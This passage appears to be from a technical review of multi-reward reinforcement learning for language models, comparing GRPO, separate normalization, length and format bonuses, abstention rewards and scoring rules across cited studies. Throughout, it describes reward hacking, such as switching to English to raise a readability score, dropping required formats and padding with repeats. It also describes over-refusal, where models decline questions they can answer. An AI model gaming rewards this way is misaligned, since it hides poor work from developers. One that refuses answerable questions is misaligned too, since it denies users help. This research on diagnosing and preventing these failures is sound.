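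Theorem 2 does not guarantee that separate normalization removes the degenerate optimum. The English paraphrase gained 0.59 in readability and lost 0.12 in BLEURT, so it still scores higher after separate normalization unless readability's standard deviation is at least 4.9 times BLEURT's. For Llama, that ratio was between 2.4 and 3.4 across the four kinds of text in the test set. In a group of only these two answers, each would get +1 on one score and −1 on the other, and they would tie. This is only one pair, and other English answers may have lost more accuracy. Still, the evidence that separate normalization keeps a model writing Japanese has to come from the training runs.

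### What happened in the translation runs

Ichihara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with those it produced before training. For Llama translating into Japanese, the GRPO model won 35.6% of comparisons and the Dr. GRPO model 42.6%, so training had made both worse. With separate normalization, the win rate was 68.8%.

The judge was not part of the reward, so training could not exploit it directly, and it can detect an answer in the wrong language. But a win rate of 35.6% doesn't show how many answers were in English, and it compares a trained model only with its own starting point. A language model's preference is also weak evidence about whether a learner of Japanese would find the text easier. The researchers list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

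The other models showed smaller effects. Qwen also exploited the readability score under GRPO, but separate normalization improved it only a little. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's limited Japanese. With Sarashina, separate normalization raised BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.69 and readability from 0.70 to 0.76 with six rollouts per prompt. Training on BLEURT alone reached a BLEURT score of 0.70, so adding the readability bonus reduced measured accuracy only slightly.

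GRPO did little or no damage to two larger models. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left BLEURT at 0.68. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised readability from 0.89 to 0.92 and lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57, while separate normalization raised BLEURT to 0.62 and left readability at 0.89. The Llama model's starting scores are similar to those of the English paraphrase, so it may often have answered in English before this training, but the paper does not report the language of its answers.

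In the runs from English into Chinese, the researchers counted the failure directly by checking the outputs with a language detector. These runs used BLEURT and a different readability measure, TRank, which works in many languages. TRank gives higher scores to harder text, so the researchers reversed its sign. In a second set of runs, they added a large penalty to the TRank score of any output not in Chinese. The table gives the results for Llama.

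| Training | Not Chinese, original reward | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| Separate normalization | 5.6% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Without the penalty, GRPO made output in the wrong language more than four times as common, while separate normalization cut it by more than half. With the penalty, the difference between the methods nearly disappeared. A 2.5-point gap in win rate between GRPO and separate normalization could be chance on a test set of about a thousand texts. Part of each win rate comes from fixing the starting model's language errors. If a trained model always wrote Chinese, won whenever the starting model didn't write Chinese, and was otherwise equally good, it would win about 57% of comparisons.

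Correcting the reward therefore worked about as well as changing the algorithm, once the researchers knew what to correct. Separate normalization had the advantage of not needing a rule about language.

Qwen did not exploit TRank under GRPO, and its win rate improved. But its TRank scores varied 12 to 23 times as much as its BLEURT scores, much as Llama's did, so a large imbalance is evidently not enough to cause exploitation. Llama already wrote something other than Chinese in 14.7% of its answers. If that rate held for every prompt, about 72% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one such answer for GRPO to reinforce. Qwen may have produced too few of these answers.

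In another test, Ichihara and colleagues separated the effect of the scale from that of the algorithm. They estimated each score's mean and standard deviation on older translation data and kept those values fixed throughout training. This also prevented the exploitation, but the results were slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group, but warn that fixed values may work poorly for some kinds of text.

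### When balance means standing still

Ichihara and colleagues also tried the method on general instructions, using a learned reward model, which tends to favour long answers, and a length reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The length reward is 1 within 10% of that length and decreases as the answer gets shorter or longer than that, so unlike a plain word count it does not encourage endless text.

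For Llama, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.37. Dr. GRPO moved both further, to 5.90 and 0.34. With separate normalization, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost unchanged from the start. Qwen showed a similar pattern. Ichihara and colleagues call staying near the starting model the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict. That is debatable, because the purpose of training is to change the model. When two normalized scores are strongly opposed, they largely cancel, leaving little for the model to learn from. Separate normalization sacrificed neither score, but the experiment did not independently measure whether the answers got better.

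### Domination by scale in other rewards

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the largest one's variance makes up 91% of the variance of the sum. Its remedy keeps the plain sum and changes only what GRPO divides it by, replacing the standard deviation with a quantity based on the correlations between components. All rollouts in a group share this divisor, so the method changes the size of an update but not the ranking of the answers, and the English paraphrase would still rank first.

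Keeping the original weights can help when developers have chosen them carefully. On programming tasks with seven weighted rewards, Hu and colleagues report that their method had a higher average score than both GRPO and *GDPO* (2026), another method with separate normalization, at all four model sizes they tried. For the largest model, their method averaged 51.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO.

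In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested the order of normalization more directly, with results they could check against known answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One reward was the share of rollouts that reached the same final answer, from 0 to 1. The other, self-certainty, measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from uniform, on a larger scale. Neither reward is a trait bonus, but GRPO combines them in the same way.

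When Joarder and colleagues added the rewards and then normalized the sum, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement. When they normalized each reward separately, the two gradients were similar in size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4% with the normalized sum and had fallen to 46.5% by step 280. With separate normalization, it peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. The setups were otherwise identical, but the researchers ran each only once.

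The drop is in the direction one would expect from too much weight on self-certainty. A model trained on that reward alone learned to write a short template that announced a first step, repeated the announcement and never gave an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. Both runs in the comparison also penalized changes to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the model overconfident. Without that penalty, separate normalization only delayed the collapse, and accuracy fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260.

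## Format and brevity rewards beside a correctness reward

Developers often combine a reward for correct answers with one for brevity or format. Unlike a readability formula, a program that counts tokens or looks for required tags makes almost no mistakes, so a model can hardly fake meeting the requirement. Training can still go wrong if the model learns this easier requirement first and loses accuracy in the process. *GDPO*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, reports the most detailed experiments on this problem, testing separate normalization of each reward on tool use, mathematics and programming.

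### Different totals, the same advantages

Suppose a prompt has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 1 if a rollout meets a requirement and 0 otherwise. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO subtracts the mean to get −0.5 and 0.5, then divides by the standard deviation of 0.71 to get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better rollout meets both requirements, the totals are 0 and 2. The standard deviation doubles along with the differences from the mean, so the advantages don't change, and GRPO reinforces the better rollout no more for meeting both requirements than for meeting one.

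Normalizing each reward separately gives different advantages for totals of 0 and 1 than for totals of 0 and 2. In the first case, only one reward varies, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. In the second, both rewards vary and each contributes those amounts, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41.

GDPO then applies batch whitening, which subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction changes nothing because each group's advantages already average zero. The division scales every rollout's sum by the same factor, which keeps the size of the update stable as developers add rewards. Without this step, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

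Normalizing each reward separately still leaves some ties. If one rollout is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong, both total 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Separate normalization gives each rollout 0.71 on one reward and −0.71 on the other, which also sum to zero. The paper claims nonzero advantages for a similar example with three rollouts, but its formula gives zero there too. The normalized values cancel whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout. A developer who cares more about correctness has to give the length reward a lower weight or change its definition.

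### Correct tool calls in the wrong layout

In the tool-use experiment, small Qwen 2.5 models learned to answer requests by calling external programs. The format reward was 1 if a response put its reasoning, tool calls and reply between separate pairs of tags in a fixed order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tools, parameter names and parameter values matched the correct ones. The researchers trained with four rollouts per prompt and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use. The table shows averages over five training runs.

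| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, though by less on the larger model. GRPO without division by the standard deviation produced tool calls with nearly the same accuracy but never in the required format, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

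The paper attributes the failure to unstable training, but the scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. Suppose four rollouts have equally good tool calls and only one has the right layout. GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, gives that rollout an advantage of 1.5. If instead one rollout has a perfect tool call and the other three have completely wrong ones, the perfect one also gets 1.5, although its lead in reward is six times as large. Without the division, the two advantages are 0.75 and 4.5, so the right layout is reinforced much less than a perfect tool call. This could explain why the model did not learn the layout, but not why it stopped using a layout that had appeared in 5% of its answers, unless another layout happened to go with better tool calls.

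### Mathematics with a 4,000-token limit

The mathematics experiment used two competing rewards, 1 point for a correct final answer and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. NVIDIA's researchers trained three models that already reasoned at length: versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training lasted 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and responses cut off at 8,000 tokens.

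For the smallest model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO. Under GRPO it recovered less and started to decline again after about 400 steps, just as the longest responses in each batch began to grow.

The table shows results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens. In these tests, the models could write up to 32,000 tokens.

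| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Every model was less accurate on AIME after training. The test had only 30 problems, so a drop of two or three points is weak evidence, even though the researchers sampled 16 responses to each problem. The Qwen model's losses of 9.1 and 6.8 points are harder to attribute to chance.

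Accuracy suffered less on easier problems. Averaged over AIME and four other test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose slightly, from 68.0% to 68.3% with GRPO and 68.8% with GDPO, and the share of responses over the limit fell from 54.2% to below 1%. A developer who pays for every token might be happy with that trade. But meeting the limit required a much bigger change on AIME than on MATH, an easier set, where only 26.0% of the model's responses had exceeded 4,000 tokens before training.

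*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same two rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose responses became much shorter than the length reward required. The average AIME response shrank from 5,698 tokens to 2,541 with GRPO and 2,255 with GDPO, although neither method gave any extra reward for going below 4,000. Response lengths vary, so a model that almost always stays under a limit must usually finish well short of it.

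### Why a smaller weight changed little

The natural remedy is to give the length reward a smaller weight. NVIDIA's researchers tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. At length weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the limit was 0.2%, 1.5% and 0.8% with GDPO, and 2.1%, 2.5% and 2.3% with GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, raising the share to 3.9% with GDPO and 4.9% with GRPO. Even then, more than 95% of responses met the limit. AIME accuracy under GRPO rose with each reduction, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but remained below the original model's.

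A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose a response within the limit is correct with probability a and a longer one with probability b. Ignoring normalization, the short response earns a + w on average, where w is the length weight, and the long one earns b. The short response is better rewarded whenever

$$w > b - a$$

If long reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.60, any brevity weight above 0.1 favours the short response, so weights of 0.25 and 1 lead to the same optimum. Lowering the weight changes the optimum only if the weight falls below the accuracy gained from the extra tokens, and that gain is often small. Training also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, which probably made long reasoning less useful there than in the tests.

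The form of the length term matters as well as its weight. In *OrderGrad* (2026), the reward for a GRPO baseline was reduced by 0.2 × L/3,072 for a response of L tokens. Cutting 1,000 tokens therefore raised the reward by 0.065, and a shorter response always scored higher unless accuracy suffered. On a problem that the model never solves, a response with no reasoning gets the highest reward. The baseline performed poorly and its output collapsed.

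Brevity can also have little effect on accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to judge whether an answer was correct and whether it was between 200 and 500 characters long. The length question almost halved the length of solutions to GSM8K's school math problems, with no significant loss of accuracy. On problems that need only a few lines of working, b − a is close to zero, and the 200-character minimum removed the reward for an empty answer.

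The inequality describes the optimum, but correctness falls early because the model learns brevity faster than accuracy. Stopping sooner, like padding, works on every problem, while getting more answers right takes a different improvement each time. When all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong, only length affects the advantages, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the length reward's weight, w. If half of those rollouts are short, they receive an advantage of about 1 whether w is 1 or 0.25. GDPO preserves the weights by applying them after normalization, but in such a group it also rewards only length.

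Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple saw a similar risk when training models to describe images (*BalCapRLa*, 2026). They wanted captions about as long as a reference caption, but they argue that a linear penalty on the difference in length would make the model settle on the reference length before it had explored better ways of describing the image. Instead, they set the reward for clear and fluent language to zero outside an acceptable range of lengths. Inside the range, length had no effect.

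An easy reward can keep influencing training long after the model has nearly maximized it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in both GDPO and GRPO. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, and only one rollout, a correct one, exceeds the length limit. GDPO's separate normalization gives that rollout 1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, a total of −2.87. A short wrong response gets −1 and 0.26, a total of −0.74. Training therefore discourages the long correct response more strongly than the wrong ones, whereas GRPO would have treated them equally. This may partly explain why GDPO enforced NVIDIA's limit so strictly.

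Wang and colleagues multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close a reward's average over the batch is to its maximum and γ sets how strong the adjustment is. If the whole batch looked like the example and γ were 1, the weights would be 1/2 for correctness and 1/16 for length. The long correct response would then get 0.26 and the short wrong ones −0.48. In 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, the method was more accurate than GDPO, though each setup had only one training run. The weight falls steadily as the reward's average rises, so a length reward that few responses earn at first still starts with nearly its full weight.

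### A length bonus for correct answers only

NVIDIA's researchers got better results by giving the length point only to correct responses. Under the original reward, a short wrong response and a long correct one both scored 1. With the conditioned bonus, the wrong response scored 0 and the correct one still scored 1. A response that was both short and correct scored 2 under either reward.

The short response now earns a(1 + w) on average, so it beats the long one only if

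$$w > \frac{b-a}{a}$$

On a hard problem with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 2. On an easy problem with a = 0.90 and b = 0.95, it rises only from 0.05 to 0.056. The condition therefore relaxes the limit mainly on problems where the model needs a longer response.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model fit this well. With GDPO and equal weights, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, that share rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%, and accuracy stayed at 93.9%. Correctness also dipped much less at the start of training. The table gives AIME accuracy and the share over the limit for each weight.

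| Length weight | GRPO, original bonus | GDPO, original bonus | GRPO, conditioned bonus | GDPO, conditioned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

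The paper concludes that conditioning the bonus makes the weight a more predictable control. This describes GRPO better than GDPO, where the share over the limit jumps between weights of 1 and 0.75 and then hardly changes.

The paper also says that GRPO could not use the looser limit to meaningfully improve accuracy. With equal weights, this is true of the average over all five test sets, which was 68.3% with either bonus. But at a weight of 0.25, GRPO with the conditioned bonus averaged 70.6%, slightly more than GDPO's 70.4% at equal weights. GDPO's main advantage was in length, with an average of 4.9% of responses over the limit, compared with 20.2% for GRPO. Much of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from the condition, and GRPO can achieve it with a well-chosen weight and no separate normalization.

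A conditioned bonus gives the model no incentive to keep wrong answers short, and *OrderGrad* notes that these are often the longest. This may be expensive for developers who care mainly about computing costs.

Fang and colleagues also restrict the comparison of lengths to correct responses, and they add a second safeguard. They calculate one gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters) for correctness, g_c, and another for length, g_ℓ. When the two conflict, they remove the part of the length gradient that opposes correctness:

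$$\tilde g_\ell = g_\ell - \frac{g_c\cdot g_\ell}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c$$

With a budget of 8,192 tokens, their model reached 56.4% on AIME, averaging 4,613 tokens per response. Across five test sets, it was more accurate than the models trained with GRPO and GDPO, and its responses were shorter and more accurate than the original model's. Because the method changes both the reward comparison and the gradient, the mathematics results do not show how much each change contributed.

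NVIDIA's programming experiment made the length bonus conditional on correctness from the start. The 7-billion-parameter model received one reward for the share of tests its code passed, and another for a short response whose code passed all of them. On four sets of problems, the model trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than the one trained with GRPO, and their responses were similar in length.

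The researchers then added a third reward for code that ran without errors, whether or not it solved the problem. With GDPO, the share of buggy programs fell on all four sets, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them. The share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. A program that runs but prints the wrong answer earns this reward in full, so the drop in tests passed may be a mild case of the same problem. With GRPO, however, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four sets.

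### Training on format and length alone

An easy reward need not compete with accuracy. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics problems without checking whether any answer was right. A response earned 1 point for a valid mathematical format. It also earned a length reward, where x is its length as a share of the maximum and p, normally 0.5, is the target:

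$$R_\ell = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x\le p\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x>p\end{cases}$$

This reward is 1 at the target and falls to −1 at the maximum length. A response in an invalid format could not score above zero in total. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. The Llama and Mistral models were versions given extra training in mathematics.

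| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format reward | Format and length rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The smaller Qwen model scored higher after training without correct answers than after training with them. Part of that lead comes from two extra AIME problems, and other researchers suspect that the earlier training data for Qwen2.5 models included some test problems. On three tests that should be free of this contamination, the model trained without correct answers still averaged 18.8%, compared with 16.3% after training on correctness. The correctness reward worked better for Llama and Mistral.

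These models had much to gain from tidier answers. About 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, when the models were mostly learning the format and dropping redundant text. When Xin and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem, the original Qwen model solved 94.0% of one test set at least once, and training on format and length raised this only to 94.4%. The rewards mostly made a model more likely to give an answer it could already reach. Well-formed responses of moderate length were more likely to be correct than others, so rewarding them also improved accuracy. NVIDIA's models, by contrast, had already learned to reason at length, and a length limit removed some of the working they relied on. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for a model without strong ability in the task.

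The target length also had to be reasonable. With p at 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy rose early and then declined. When the researchers instead added a length-proportional reward to the correctness reward, 52.9% of responses reached the maximum length by step 54, and accuracy dropped sharply. Even with the default target, some responses on hard problems repeated phrases, which the researchers suggest may be a way of exploiting the length reward.

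### One answer format for every task

Omitting a format reward can also cause trouble if the main reward does not check the format. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The instructions for GSM8K required four hash signs before the final answer, while those for Hendrycks-MATH, a harder set, required a box around it in LaTeX.

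With each of three learned reward models, the policy ended up using the box for every problem. Its score on GSM8K fell from 32.0% to zero, while its score on Hendrycks-MATH rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%, depending on the reward model. The zero is therefore a poor measure of the policy's arithmetic. The policy had stopped following a formatting instruction that the reward models apparently overlooked, and one format for all problems is easier to learn than two.

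The same Qwen model reached 95.3% on GSM8K when the reward for mathematics came from a program that compared the final number with the right answer. A Llama model of similar size also did badly with the three learned reward models, and its GSM8K score fell from 60.5% to between 1.2% and 16.2%. But its scores on Hendrycks-MATH also fell, so the format may not have been the only problem for Llama.

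## Rewards for hedging and for declining to answer

A language model that is unsure of a fact can guess, qualify its answer, or decline to give one. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so developers who want fewer false statements often reward the model for qualifying its answer or declining. The size of that reward determines which questions the model should answer.

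Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −c, and "I don't know" earns a. A model with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for errors and a reward of 0.3 for declining (c = 0, a = 0.3), the model should answer whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 and no reward for declining, the threshold is 50%. Keeping that penalty and adding a reward of 0.5 for declining raises the threshold to 75%.

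Always declining is optimal when the model's chance of being right is below the threshold on every question. At a = 1 the threshold is 100%, whatever the penalty. A smaller reward for declining can have the same effect on a weak model. With c = 1 and a = 0.5, a model that has a 70% chance of being right on each question earns 0.4 on average by answering and 0.5 by declining, so it does best by never answering, even though it would usually be right.

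A bonus for hedging phrases has no such threshold. Suppose the model earns an extra h for writing "I may be wrong", whether or not it is wrong. The phrase adds h at any value of p, so the model should hedge as readily on a question it gets right 99% of the time as on one it gets right 10% of the time. The model gives up its chance of earning 1 when it declines, but it keeps that chance when it adds the phrase. A bonus of this kind made the caveats-only answer win in the thawed-chicken example.

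### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO in *TruthRL* to train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and the models could consult up to 50 web pages for each. The researchers also tried other rewards for declining, including −1, the same as for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at zero.

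The table shows results on CRAG for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more often at each higher reward for declining, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that raising this reward from 0 to 0.5 should make the model give up answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. The share of questions it declined rose by 9.7 percentage points and the share it answered correctly fell by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right. That figure was 17% when the reward rose from −1 to −0.5, also within the predicted range, but 13% when it rose from −0.5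 to 0, below the predicted minimum of 25%. These are net differences between separate training runs, so they are only a rough test of the formula.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0.5 for declining makes models decline too often and that 0 strikes the best balance. But their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, gives no credit for declining, so it matches the reward of 0 by design. If declining were worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the milder conclusion that developers can tune this reward. It reports that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

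A very high refusal rate is sometimes appropriate. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without access to documents declined about 91% of the time on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. It had answered only 7.9% correctly before training, so declining nearly everything was reasonable with a threshold of 50%.

A faulty grader led to a refusal rate that is much harder to defend. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule, the trained model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and declined the rest. They explain that the rule could not recognize partly correct answers or subtle errors. Suppose a rule accepts only half of correct answers because the others use different wording. A model that is right 90% of the time then gets the same reward as an accurately graded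 model that is right 45% of the time, which is below the threshold, so it gets more reward by declining.

Training a model on examples of refusal can also make it decline questions it could answer. The researchers fine-tuned one model to write "I don't know" for every question it had failed in 256 attempts. It then declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, although the original model solved 83.0% of them. The model trained with a reward of 0 for declining refused only 2.7%.

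### Setting the reward for each question

Developers can instead give a larger reward for declining questions that the model is likely to get wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for a model that searches for information. Before training, the researchers estimate how often an earlier version answers each question correctly. Leaving aside an adjustment factor, the reward for declining is 1 minus that success rate. If the model's success rate hasn't changed, it should answer when that rate is above 50%.

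The incentive becomes odd as the model improves. If the earlier version succeeded 20% of the time, the reward for declining is 0.8. With no penalty for errors, answering then has a lower expected reward than declining until the model is right 80% of the time. The method also adjusts the reward with a penalty calculated over each batch, to discourage the model from collapsing into refusal.

Wei and colleagues tried a cruder version, giving the model a reward of 1 for declining any question it had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered their measure on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels marking these questions, which stayed fixed as the model learned.

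### Refusing questions that the model can answer

The threshold describes the best policy, but training may not reach that policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty for errors can make a model decline questions it can answer correctly.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and declining scores 0, so the threshold for answering is 75%. The model gets half of the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. It would average 0.40 per question if it answered only the easy half, but it averages −0.70 if it answers everything. Early in training, any change that makes the model decline more often across the board raises the reward, and such a change can be easier to learn than the difference between easy and hard questions. Once the model rarely answers, it has few chances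 to discover that answering the easy questions raises the reward. Its average reward climbs from −0.70 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

One might expect the KL penalty to stop this. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, v the logarithm of the odds of answering, and v₀ the value of v before training. If answering earns m on average, the training signal for v on that question is

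$$s(1-s)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

The bracket contains the reward for answering and the KL penalty's pull towards the original model. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. So the pull almost disappears when the model has almost stopped answering.

Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a mix of easy and hard factual questions on which answering every question lost points. The first token of each response had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, measured on 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

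In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had therefore suppressed answers to easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly in a single run but started answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average and the questions share parameters, so that learning to decline one affects the others. Many training runs may not meet these conditions. Che and colleagues suggest that the first probably did not hold for the models in *TruthRL*. The CRAG results are consistent with this, since the Llama model gave more right answers than wrong ones before training. The *TruthRL* models also declined in ordinary sentences, whereas Che and colleagues tested only a choice made at the first token.

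Some methods apply no KL penalty to declining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets the model stop at any token and receive a fixed reward, which developers adjust to control how often it stops. The reference model never takes this action, so the usual KL penalty is undefined for stopping, and the method calculates the penalty only over the other tokens.

A larger penalty for errors may not produce the threshold that developers intended either. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts decline and one answers. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the effective threshold is 50%. A penalty of 4.5 should set the threshold at 82%, so the model learns to answer questions it should decline. This is one of several ways group normalization can cause overconfidence.

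### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Developers can also train a model to answer every question and state how confident it is. The reward for expressing doubt then has to depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose "I may be wrong" adds 0.1 to the reward after a wrong answer and subtracts 0.1 after a right one. The phrase then raises the expected reward only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the model states a probability instead, a scoring rule can make the reward depend on correctness in the same way.

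A scoring rule is proper if the model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the model is right with probability p, its average score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. At p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. If the score were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, rather than its square, stating 100% would still average 0.30, but stating 70% would average 0.42, so the model would do better to exaggerate.

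Honesty about an answer does not make the answer good. When q = p, the average Brier score is p(1 − p), which is zero for a model that is always right and also for one that is always wrong. A model trained on this score alone can give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn about this degenerate optimum in earlier methods. Their own reward adds a point for a correct answer. Writing o for the outcome, it is

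$$R = o-(q-o)^2$$

When the model's stated confidence q equals its answer's true chance p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model now does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance accurately.

The same approach works for any bounded proper scoring rule if correctness has enough weight. It fails for the logarithmic score, where the penalty at stated confidence q is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an honest attempt has a higher expected score than a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence only when the model has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

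Even the Brier version gives little reward for improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from zero to 10% increases the expected reward, p², by only 0.01, whereas a plain correctness reward would rise by 0.10. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the same improvement adds 0.11.

### Training on stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. They used GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the group's standard deviation.

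The table gives results on HotpotQA, plus calibration error averaged over six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
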